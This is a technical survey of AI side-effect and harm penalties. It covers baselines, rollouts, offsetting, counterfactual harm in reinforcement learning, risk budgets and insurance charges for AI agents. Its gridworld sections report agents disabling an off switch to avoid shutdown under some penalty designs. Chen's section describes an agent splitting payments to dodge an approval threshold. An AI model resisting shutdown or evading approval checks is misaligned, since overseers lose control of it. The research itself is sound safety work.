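where Vₖ is the value, k steps into the rollout, of whatever option the penalty is meant to protect. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, and let the option be worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the future in which the agent does nothing scores 1, and the future with the vase on the belt scores 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The penalty is 0.81. Without rollouts it would be zero, because the vase is whole in both states when the comparison is made.

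The correction can be large. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent faces shutdown after two steps unless it disables an off switch. Comparing "disable" with doing nothing for one step gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next. Comparing it with doing nothing throughout gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of γ = 0.996. They compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterward, whereas the discounted average covers the whole future.

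### Dangers the agent has already set up

Rollouts still leave a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes with this example. An agent must open the door to leave the house and go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for it. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent goes on to close the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the vase breaks in the baseline as well. Walking away therefore adds no penalty, and the agent has no reason to take an extra step to close the door. In the initial inaction baseline, the agent stays at home with the door shut and the vase intact, so the actual agent would have to close the door to avoid the penalty.

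The same thing can happen at a red light. A car accelerates towards its destination and then keeps its speed unless the driver brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead. The penalty for accelerating already included the predicted collision, so from then on hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking is a deviation from it that may itself incur a penalty. Compared with a car that never left its parking space, hitting the pedestrian is a very large effect and stopping at the light is a very small one. (Stepwise penalties can also be inconsistent over time, so that an agent makes a plan and later has reason to abandon it.)

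### When doing nothing causes a crash

All of this assumes that doing nothing (the no-op) is fairly harmless. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment means driving off the road. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee over the passenger, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. The same comparison would also count staying in lane as a large benefit to other people.

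The initial inaction baseline handles this better because it compares the driver with someone who never left home. But it requires a starting point from which to imagine the agent doing nothing. In a training run, that is the start of the run, but there is no obvious choice for a person or a program that runs for years.

The remaining option is to replace the no-op with a sensible way of acting, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues consider this a better baseline for the car but warn that it is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Braking can also serve as the default, and some researchers have trained vehicles that way.

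### Tests in small worlds

In 2018 and 2019 Krakovna and colleagues tested the first three baselines with each of the three deviation measures. They used simple learning agents in gridworlds of a few dozen squares and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used a third in which a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box permanently into a corner, while on a slightly longer route it pushes the box aside. For each penalty and each world, they chose the weight β that gave the best behaviour.

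| Measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | pushed the box into the corner | pushed the box into the corner; offset if discounted | pushed the box into the corner |
| Relative reachability | took the sushi | offset in three of four versions | behaved well |
| Attainable utility | took the sushi | offset, in one version only some of the time | behaved well |

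The unreachability penalty did not lead the agent to interfere with the sushi, but only because it could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

Only one version of relative reachability did not cause offsetting under the initial inaction baseline. It ignored the number of steps needed to reach a state and penalized only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version did not penalize it, and the agent had no reason to put the vase back. This supports the idea that offsetting comes partly from penalizing changes that aren't losses.

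With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Those two worlds therefore test whether a penalty spoils behaviour that was already good. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage, and the choice of baseline made no difference there.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, changing one feature of their method at a time. The agent behaved well in all five with the full version, which used stepwise inaction, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses. With the starting-state baseline, it interfered by blocking a pallet that was already moving. With initial inaction, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. With a penalty for losses only, it disabled the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues also found that loss-only penalties led agents to disable the switch, at least under initial inaction.

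With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. This may be because Krakovna and colleagues chose the best weight for each world, while Turner and colleagues used a standard one.

These experiments show that the predicted incentives are real and that a simple learner will find them. They give little evidence of how often such incentives would matter in a larger world, because the researchers designed each grid to contain one particular incentive.

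### Later tests

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, even though the penalty protected only one randomly generated goal. This is much stronger evidence than the gridworld results that the general method can work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

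The future-tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues published the same year, replaces the penalty with a bonus. At each step the agent earns a small extra reward for being able to complete tasks that someone might give it later. Each possible task is to reach a particular state. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer complete any task that needs the vase intact.

Without a baseline, this bonus encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a world of two states, where the default action leads from the first to the second and there is no way back. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that cares only about the bonus will stay in the first state unless the task of reaching the second is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching the first.

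One way to remove the incentive to interfere is to add an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the beginning. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only when both have completed it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs m, the bonus is γ to the power of the larger number, so it is never more than γᵐ, the bonus for following the baseline. In a deterministic world, no policy can therefore earn a higher bonus than the baseline policy, and the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi. An incentive to interfere can also be defined precisely as one that exists if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy.

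The results matched the proof. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with one. Both versions avoided the side effects in the vase and box worlds. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. This approximate version still caused some side effects, including about one per episode in the hardest puzzle, where an agent with no bonus caused three.

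The proof does not cover random events. If a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time, the agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and take care of the vase on all the others. A baseline that averages over both cases would not produce this behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the baseline should use the same random events as the agent's actual course of action, which amounts to holding the noise fixed in a structural causal model. They do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

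*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the original reasons. Comparison with the starting state penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, whereas the stepwise baseline penalises each effect only once and does not penalise inaction. These reasons do not address the problem of the open door.

### Which undoing to allow

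Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own action, but we only want the agent to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) attribute the difference to the task. The agent took the vase off the belt to save it, so putting it back defeats the task. Letting in the wind was not part of going to the store, so closing the door does not interfere with that task.

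No baseline contains this information. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo anything, which prevents bad offsetting but means the agent leaves the door open. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent has reason to undo all its effects, so it prevents the delayed damage, but the vase ends up broken. The starting state baseline gives the agent reason to close the door and leave the vase alone, but also to keep the sushi from the customer.

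Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The agent would earn a reward in every state in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then lose the agent the later rewards. They argue that it is fair to ask this of the designer because a task description should include what the task is meant to achieve, even though nobody can list everything an agent should not do.

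If the reward can't be changed, one can restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent takes the vase off the belt, the baseline becomes a world in which the vase is off the belt and the agent does nothing more. On the trip to the store, the reward comes only on arrival, so until then the baseline is still the house with its door shut. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. It also needs a rollout at each restart, or the agent could avoid the penalty for damage it had set in motion but that had not yet happened.

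A penalty that uses the initial inaction baseline does not fit a standard Markov decision process, because that baseline depends on how long the agent has been running, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. One remedy is to compare the agent's whole planned course of action with a whole course of inaction, once, at the start.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then close the door behind it but have no reason to tear down an old bridge. The comparison would still not count damage that appears after the period ends.

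Changing the reward is the most convincing of these repairs, but whoever writes the reward must then solve the problem that the baseline was meant to solve. It also does not help with the rescuer who steals the wallet, because a reward for every moment the man is alive gives the rescuer no reason to leave him his wallet.

### Who sets the default

Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so if we compare her choice with giving them away, Alice has harmed him. Hardly anyone would agree that she has, and philosophers call this the omission problem.

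Richens and colleagues solve this by setting the default to Alice giving Bob no clubs, so keeping them does no harm. Their stated reason for this default is that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob golf clubs. If Bob had paid for them, the default would presumably be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use Batman and Robin to discuss the same problem. Their default is a level of well-being, not an action, and someone suffers harm only if they end up below it. If the default is life without the golf clubs, Batman does not harm Robin by withholding them. If Batman is Robin's caddy, Robin can expect to have his clubs, and withholding them harms him. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip suffers harm if the default is to receive one. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for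 example in a case of euthanasia, and therefore about whether there was harm.

In the 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues take the opposite view. For them the baseline represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". They use it to filter out events that the agent did not cause, so a bad outcome that would have happened by default does not count as a side effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact, which is how side-effects research uses baselines, from a standard for judging performance. It cites Kosoy's proposal for such a standard, which is how well things would go if the agent always left the decision to a human.

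The descriptive view needs no agreement about ethics, and it doesn't license an agent to correct everything that falls short of an ideal. But it can't count neglect as harm. If the baseline is inaction, the doctor who waited did no harm by waiting, and would have done none even if the patient had died. That conclusion is absurd for a doctor on duty, though it would be acceptable for a passer-by.

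"Doing nothing" is not always a neutral description, because it could mean that the agent is switched off, that nobody ever built it, or that it is running but produces no output. If the agent controls a drug pump, the pump might stop in the first case, a nurse might do the job by hand in the second, and the pump might keep running at its last setting in the third. Someone has to choose which of these is the default, and that choice can determine whether the agent counts as having harmed the patient.

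Comparing the agent's course of action with what would have happened without the agent is useful for finding what difference the agent made. A default policy based on the agent's duties is a useful baseline for judging whether someone is worse off than if the agent had done its job. This second kind of baseline is common in medicine. For example, *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) defines "doing no harm" relative to the existing standard of care.

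The choice of comparison can change the result completely. Li and colleagues allow harm to be measured against either one fixed action or the action a reference policy would have taken in the same state. In their test on data for 8,916 simulated HIV patients, the reference was the same group of drug combinations every month. Against that reference, the treatment policy in the data had an estimated harm rate of 38 per cent. If that policy had been its own reference, the rate would have been zero by definition.

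*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes insuring AI agents action by action. Before an agent does anything with outside consequences, the system compares the action's risk with that of a safe default and charges for the difference. The default is the action that serves the same intention with the least outside commitment. For sending an email it is saving a draft, for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is recording the proposed deletion. The agent's operator has a motive to choose a riskier default, because that would lower the charge. A contract therefore fixes these pairs in advance, so the operator can't pick a default after seeing the charge.

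Fixing the default in advance prevents that kind of manipulation, but the default can still cause harm. If the default is to draft payments without sending them, an agent that only drafts payments is never counted as causing harm, even if a supplier goes bankrupt while waiting for the money.

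## Adding up harm over many steps

An agent can compare each action with a default policy, but it still needs a way to add up the comparisons. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues sketch how a learning agent could use their measure of harm in a Markov decision process, for example to choose treatments for major depression with standard care as the default.

### A harm penalty at every step

In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation defines the value of an action as the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what follows. Richens and colleagues subtract a harm penalty from each reward:

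Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) − λh(s, a, s′) + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)]

The outer sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the inner one over the actions a′ that the agent's policy π might choose there. The harm term is

h(s, a, s′) = Σ P(S′_ā = s* | s, a, s′) × max{0, R(s, ā, s*) − R(s, a, s′)}

where ā is the default action in state s, and s* is a state it might have led to.

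The harm term is the single-decision formula with one step's reward in place of the person's utility. It compares the immediate rewards of the action and the default from the same state, so later effects don't count. Richens and colleagues expect the resulting agent to avoid gains in total reward that come with too much harm. That is right if every action has its full effect within one step. Otherwise it can go wrong in both directions, as two invented examples show. In both, the default is to do nothing, which gives a reward of 0 at every step, and there is no discounting.

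Suppose that lighting a fuse has no immediate effect, but one step later the explosion gives someone a reward of −10. When the agent lights the fuse, the reward is 0, the same as for leaving it alone, so the harm at that step is zero. At the next step the fuse is already burning, and every action, including the default, brings a reward of −10, so the harm is zero again.

The loss still enters Q as ordinary reward, so an agent with nothing to gain will not light the fuse, but harm aversion plays no part in that choice. Suppose the explosion is equally likely to make the person lose 10 or gain 12. Lighting the fuse then has an expected gain of 1 and, compared with leaving it alone, an expected harm of 5. If this were a single decision, its harm-penalised value would be 1 − 5λ, and the agent would refuse for any λ above 0.2. The Bellman equation gives a value of 1 for every λ, so the agent lights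 the fuse even when λ is 100.

Surgery has the opposite problem. Suppose the patient loses 3 units of utility now and gains 8 at the next step. The first step counts as 3 units of harm. The second counts as neither harm nor benefit, because the operation has already happened and the default action would preserve the gain just as well. The total is 3 units of harm and no benefit, even though the patient ends up 5 units better off. The value of surgery is 5 − 3λ, so the agent refuses to operate once λ exceeds 5/3.

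### Comparing long-run values

The inaction rollout solved a similar problem for side effects by comparing two futures instead of two moments. An agent can do the same for harm by simulating future steps under the default policy.

Let V_D(s) be the total reward to expect from state s onward under the default policy D. Let Q_D(s, a) be the total to expect if the agent takes action a once and then follows D. The difference,

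A_D(s, a) = Q_D(s, a) − V_D(s)

is the advantage of the action, or what a single departure from the default gains or loses in the long run. Lighting the fuse that is certain to cost 10 has an advantage of −10, and every action after that has an advantage of 0. Surgery has an advantage of 5, and the steps after it have 0. If harm is a negative advantage, the fuse does 10 units of harm and the surgery none.

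A result known as the performance difference lemma guarantees that this method neither loses an effect nor counts it twice. It goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to know how far a program can change its policy and still be sure of improving. For an agent with policy π,

V_π(s₀) − V_D(s₀) = E[A_D(s₀, a₀) + γA_D(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_D(s₂, a₂) + …]

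where the average is over the paths that π produces. The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) takes a few lines. The average advantage at step t equals the average of rₜ + γV_D(sₜ₊₁) − V_D(sₜ). When one adds up the steps with their discounts, every V_D after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is the agent's total reward minus V_D(s₀). *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) has a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

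The average must cover the states that the agent visits, which can differ from those the default policy would visit. A hospital that has records only of patients on standard care may therefore misjudge a new policy. Kakade and Langford show how much it can learn from such records. Suppose the agent follows the new policy with probability α at each step and the default otherwise. Let A be the new policy's average advantage over the states that the default visits, and let ε be the largest gain or loss it has on average in any one state. The mixture is sure to improve on the default if

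A > 2αγε ÷ (1 − γ(1 − α))

With γ = 0.9, A = 0.5 and ε = 1, this holds only while α is below about 4 per cent.

Advantages are also a weak measure of harm because they are averages. The treatment that raised survival from 50 to 80 per cent while killing a tenth of patients has an advantage of 0.3, and the gamble with the fuse has an advantage of 1, so neither would count as harmful. Finding the harm to individuals requires comparing the two futures with the noise held fixed, keeping only the losses, and then taking the average. The cancellation in the proof still works with this change. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) has a version of the lemma for a controller that faces a fixed sequence of disturbances.

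### Per-step harm and whole-course harm

None of these papers on the lemma is about harm, but the same cancellation leads to a simple result about it. Take one actual course of T steps. Let Wₖ be the person's total welfare if the agent acts as it really did for the first k steps and follows the default from then on, with the same noise throughout. W₀ then belongs to the default course and W_T to what happened. Replacing the steps one at a time gives

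W_T − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_T − W_T₋₁)

So the gains and losses of the separate steps add up exactly to the difference between the two courses. Harm, however, leaves out the gains. The harm of step k is max{0, Wₖ₋₁ − Wₖ}, and the harm of the whole course is max{0, W₀ − W_T}. Since leaving out gains can only raise the total,

sum of per-step harm ≥ whole-course harm

The two differ by the steps' total losses or their total gains, whichever is smaller, so they are equal only if no step makes up for any part of another's loss.

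For example, suppose the intensive-care patient's doctor waits on the first day and gives a double dose on the second, which takes off 4 points instead of 2. The default is the normal dose on both days.

| | Final severity | Severity added over both days |
|---|---|---|
| Default on both days | 6 | 12 |
| Wait, then default | 8 | 16 |
| Wait, then double dose (what happened) | 6 | 14 |
| Sum of per-step harm | 2 | 4 |
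| Whole-course harm | 0 | 2 |

If only the final condition matters, the double dose completely makes up for the delay, and the whole course is harmless. The total of the per-step harms is still 2, because waiting made things worse by 2 and the later gain does not offset that harm.

How harm divides between steps also depends on what the default policy would do next. If that policy would stamp out a burning fuse, lighting the fuse does no harm, and leaving it to burn does all 10 units. The gains and losses still add up to the same total.

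### Whether a later benefit cancels harm

Benefits should clearly offset harms in some cases. The pain of an operation and the recovery that follows come from the same act, and the long-run comparison already offsets one against the other. It is less clear whether to offset a harm when a separate, later act makes up for it.

In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar recalls Feinberg's example of a backpacker who breaks into a hunting lodge. The backpacker clearly owes the owner compensation, even if breaking in was justified. Suppose the damage is 10 and the backpacker later pays 10. Harm measured over the whole course of action is then zero, while harm measured per step is 10 whether or not the backpacker pays. The per-step figure fits better with the idea of a debt, since it would be odd to owe compensation for a harm if paying it meant there had never been a harm.

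The two measures also give an agent different incentives. If the agent maximises the owner's welfare minus λ times the harm, paying is worth 10 to it under per-step harm and 10 + 10λ under whole-course harm. So a whole-course penalty gives it more reason to make amends. But the same penalty lets an agent that intends to pay break in for any reason without incurring a harm penalty. Similarly, an agent that has just done someone a favour worth 10 can take 10 back without a harm penalty, like the rescuer who steals the wallet.

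Per-step harm is the better measure of what an agent has done to someone, while whole-course harm is closer to how much repair it still owes them. An agent meant to both avoid and repair harm would need a penalty on each measure. Neither measure should offset one person's loss with another's gain. If an agent lowers Anna's welfare by 10 and raises Ben's by 10, Anna's harm is 10 on either measure, as long as one calculates it before adding their welfare together.

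### Harm already done

When an agent is penalized for harm at each step, past penalties don't affect its next choice, because they are the same whatever it does. Lazar discusses this position, the Prospective View, mainly in connection with war. An army may have already caused as many civilian deaths as its aim could justify, yet achieved nothing. On the Prospective View, it should now count only the deaths still to come. The rival Quota View holds that an aim justifies only a fixed total of harm, and that the army must stop once it reaches that total.

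Lazar tests both views on a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Pulling a lever may send it down a track where it stops harmlessly. If the lever sends it onto a loop instead, it kills one person there and comes round again, and the agent faces the same choice with a new person on the loop. Suppose that saving five people justifies at most one expected death.

After one death, the Quota View forbids another pull even if the trolley has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping, which seems far too strict. The Prospective View allows a pull every time, however many people have already died. If each pull has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the trolley, a policy of pulling until it stops has an expected total of one death, so the policy is acceptable at the outset. But it also has a one in sixteen chance of killing four or more people.

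Lazar proposes a Discount View, on which the reasons for saving the five weaken with each death but never disappear. Part of the reason to save them is that their lives are worth living, and this part doesn't weaken. Another part is that they have a claim to help, which weakens once they have had a fair chance and others have died for their sake. If five different people took their place after the first death, the new five would have a claim at full strength. The view explains the judgments about the trolley quite well, but Lazar doesn't say how fast the reasons should weaken. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters also has no reason to accept any discount.

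An agent could follow such a rule if its harm aversion rose with the harm it had already done while pursuing the same goal. The state would then have to include a running total of that harm.

### Many small risks

A rule that forbids any act whose chance of harming someone exceeds a limit, without weighing harm against benefit, does little to limit the total risk over many acts. If an agent performs 30 independent acts, each with a 2 per cent chance of harming someone, the chance that it harms at least one person is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

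Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use this kind of accumulation to argue against moral theories that prohibit some acts absolutely. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots the skier first. One such theory allows killing a deliberate attacker but never someone who endangers others by accident. If the theory tolerates a 5 per cent chance of error and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both has a 7.8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. The theory could assess the shots separately and allow both. But it would then forbid a good enough marksman to kill both skiers with one bullet, because that single act would exceed the limit, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters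 morally.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply by applying the limit to each potential victim. Each skier faces only a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that this favours spreading risk over as many people as possible. In his example the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. The rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because no resident of any city has more than a 10 per cent chance of dying.

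One could instead apply the limit to everything an agent does. Huemer replies that this would rule out criminal courts in any large society. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the courts convict only people whose chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000. After about 1,025 convictions, the chance that the courts had convicted at least one innocent person would still exceed the limit. If the limit applied to each juror separately, the evidence needed to convict a defendant would depend on which other trials the jurors had sat on.

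Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice by itself. Suppose it is permissible for one person to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so in separate emergencies, although it is practically certain (99.996 per cent) that at least one of them will kill someone innocent. It would be strange if one person who met the same thousand emergencies over a lifetime had to stop partway because they had used up a "moral risk budget". Tarsney counts the marksman's single bullet as two choices, since the marksman could have spared either skier. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and shooting both is impermissible under the theory. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

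These difficulties come from having a sharp limit on probability. Huemer suggests that if a wrong has weight W, a probability p of committing it should have weight p × W. Thirty acts that each carry a 2 per cent chance of the wrong then have a total weight of 0.6W, however they are grouped. An expected-harm penalty has the same property, so the grouping doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility.

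Even a fairly strict prohibition can take this form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never right, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be justified. The cap on benefits also limits how many risky acts can be justified together. If every death counts separately, each act with a 2 per cent risk has an expected harm of 20, so a series of more than five such acts can't be worthwhile as a whole.

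Without such a cap, weighing expected harm against benefit does not limit the total expected harm, so an agent will take the 2 per cent risk a thousand times if the benefit is large enough each time. Some philosophers, including Hansson and Tenenbaum, also doubt that expected values capture what is wrong with imposing risks. Someone who recklessly endangers another person may wrong them even if no harm results and the counterfactual harm is therefore zero.

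### Charging for the running total

A limit on each act also gives an agent a reason to divide a large act into small ones. If payments of 10,000 dollars need approval and payments of 1,000 do not, the agent can avoid the check by making ten small payments. (Damage that begins only past some threshold creates a similar gap, since each step may stay below it.) Chen's working paper on insuring AI agents offers a way to close this gap by making the charge for an action depend on what the agent has already done.

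For an action a with safe default ā, the basic charge is

c(a) = ρ(L | a) − ρ(L | ā)

Here L is the loss at the end of the whole process, so it includes delayed damage. It assumes the agent follows a fixed policy after the action. The function ρ measures risk. Chen's main example is the entropic measure, (1/θ) × log E[exp(θL)], which gives extra weight to large losses. A 2 per cent chance of losing 10 has an average loss of 0.2, but its entropic risk is about 2.7 when θ = 0.5.

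To deal with splitting, Chen groups actions within what he calls an underwriting boundary, such as all payments in one currency by one company within a certain period. Let E be the total exposure so far within the boundary and ΔE the amount that the next action adds. The charge for that action is

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ is a function that starts at zero and never falls as exposure rises. Suppose exposure is in thousands of dollars and Φ(E) = E². A single payment of 10,000 then costs 100. Ten payments of 1,000 cost 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also adds up to 100. If each payment were priced as though it were the first, the ten would cost only 10.

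Chen's no-splitting theorem states that the total charge is Φ(final exposure) − Φ(initial exposure), however the agent divides its actions. The proof uses the same cancellation as the performance difference lemma. The result holds for any Φ, but the charge for each additional dollar rises with exposure only if Φ curves upward, as E² does.

For the theorem to be useful, the insurer must be able to observe the exposure, attribute it to the right party and update it before pricing the next action. The likely loss must also depend on past actions within the boundary only through their total. This second condition fails if the order of actions matters. For example, an agent can back up a database and then delete it, or delete it and then back up what is left. The two operations are the same, but only the second order loses the data. Chen warns that when order matters, an operator can lower the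 charge by choosing the order of actions.

The theorem also does not prevent an agent from reducing the charge by splitting harm across separate totals. With the same Φ, five payments of 1,000 from each of two separately insured companies incur a charge of 25 + 25 = 50, half the charge for making all ten from one. Chen proposes treating companies under common control as one, using rolling time windows, and preventing operators from resetting the total by opening a new session or working through another agent. In practice, preventing splitting depends mostly on these rules, and the theorem assumes that they work.

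Chen also proves a probabilistic bound on the total charge for an agent that starts with a budget B₀. Before each action, the system calculates a cautious upper estimate of the basic charge c(a), counting negative charges as zero. If the estimate is within the remaining budget, the system allows the action and deducts the estimate. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human. If the probability that every estimate is at least as high as the true charge is at least 1 − δ, then the true charges for the allowed actions add up to at most B₀ with at least that probability.

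Each act in the earlier example has a 2 per cent chance of harm. If each counts as 0.02 against a budget of 0.4, the agent must stop after 20 acts, when the chance that it has harmed someone is about 33 per cent. The hard part is making sure that the estimated chances of harm are high enough. A common statistical method for producing these estimates assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration, but an agent can break that assumption by choosing its actions in response to the estimates.

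The budget theorem covers the basic charge c, not the charge based on Φ. The two results therefore support each other only if Φ matches the underlying risk, a question Chen leaves to a companion paper. When ρ is a plain average and the continuation policy always takes the safe default, the performance difference lemma implies that the budget also limits how much the agent's whole course of action can add to the expected loss, apart from the chance δ that the estimates are too low. Chen does not draw this conclusion.

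An agent cannot restore its budget by reducing risk or repairing damage, since negative charges count as zero. The budget resembles per-step harm in this respect. It also shares the main fault of the Quota View: once the budget runs out, the system blocks even an important action with a tiny risk, unless a human intervenes. Chen does not claim that the charges improve outcomes overall. An agent with no safer way to do its job may refuse to do it, and a charge on one action may push the agent towards another that turns out worse.

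## What the agent assumes about its own later choices

Many actions help or harm people mainly through what the agent does next. Starting a patient on a drug that needs weekly blood tests may be a good idea if the doctor will do the tests and a bad one otherwise. So to work out the harm of such an action, we need to assume a policy that the agent will follow afterwards, called a continuation policy.

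The four obvious assumptions about the agent's later choices are that it will follow its actual policy, follow the best policy available to it, follow a default policy such as standard care, or do nothing. Clinical statisticians sometimes assume the best policy. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025), for example, values a treatment rule for one stage by assuming that optimal rules are followed at all later stages. Another approach is to specify every step in advance, so that no assumption about later choices is needed. *Smooth Multi-Policy Causal Effect Estimation in Longitudinal Settings* (2026) compares treating a patient at all 15 time steps with three alternatives: never treating, starting at step 5, and stopping after step 10.

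### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers discuss this problem using a case that Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives Smith's version. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and end up with a second-rate job. If she accepts and doesn't write it, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but she won't write it if she accepts.

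Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the student, and declining is the baseline. The formula from Richens et al. then gives the following results for accepting, with a reliable colleague included for comparison.

| Assumed conduct after accepting | Procrastinate accepts | Reliable colleague accepts |
|---|---|---|
| What the professor would actually do | harm of 5 | benefit of 5 |
| The best available policy | benefit of 5 | benefit of 5 |
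| A default policy of keeping promises | benefit of 5 | benefit of 5 |
| Doing nothing | harm of 5 | harm of 5 |

We can distinguish the two professors only if we assume that the agent will follow its actual policy. If we assume instead that it will do nothing, making the promise counts as harmful even when the agent goes on to keep it. Similarly, inaction rollouts can repeatedly penalise a driver for steering to stay on a winding road, as a commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out.

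The actual policy can also count the same failure twice when we add up the harm of each step. Suppose that once Procrastinate has accepted, the baseline is to write the review. Accepting counts as 5 units of harm because she won't write it, and not writing it then counts as 10 more. The total is 15, although the student is only 5 units worse off than if Procrastinate had declined. If the continuation policy is promise-keeping instead, accepting is a benefit of 5 and not writing is a harm of 10, so the net harm is 5, which matches the student's actual loss.

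### Actualism and possibilism

Actualists think Procrastinate should not accept, because they hold that an agent ought to do whatever would turn out best given what the agent would in fact do afterwards. Possibilists think she should accept, because they hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts the agent could perform over a lifetime. Both sides can agree that she is able to write the review. They disagree about whether "accept and write" is an option that should count when she decides how to reply.

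*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) draws a similar distinction for machines. Its logic has one operator for what an agent ought to do at a given moment, ignoring what would be optimal later, and another for what an agent ought to do if it will always follow its optimal policy.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. Procrastinate accepts, as possibilism requires, and the student gets no job. Possibilism would still require her to accept if the student's life depended on the review. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and also a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write it.

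A friend who knows her habits should surely advise her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman denies that this follows. In his example, a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right. We should not tell the child to turn right, even though the child ought to do so. Christopher Woodard gives a case with no moral stakes, in which someone afraid of flying would not board the plane even if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should buy one. Michael Zimmerman accepts that she should, because boarding is within her control, but this is hard to defend to someone about to waste her money.

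Actualism lets people escape duties by having bad characters. In an extreme case, a murderer could avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

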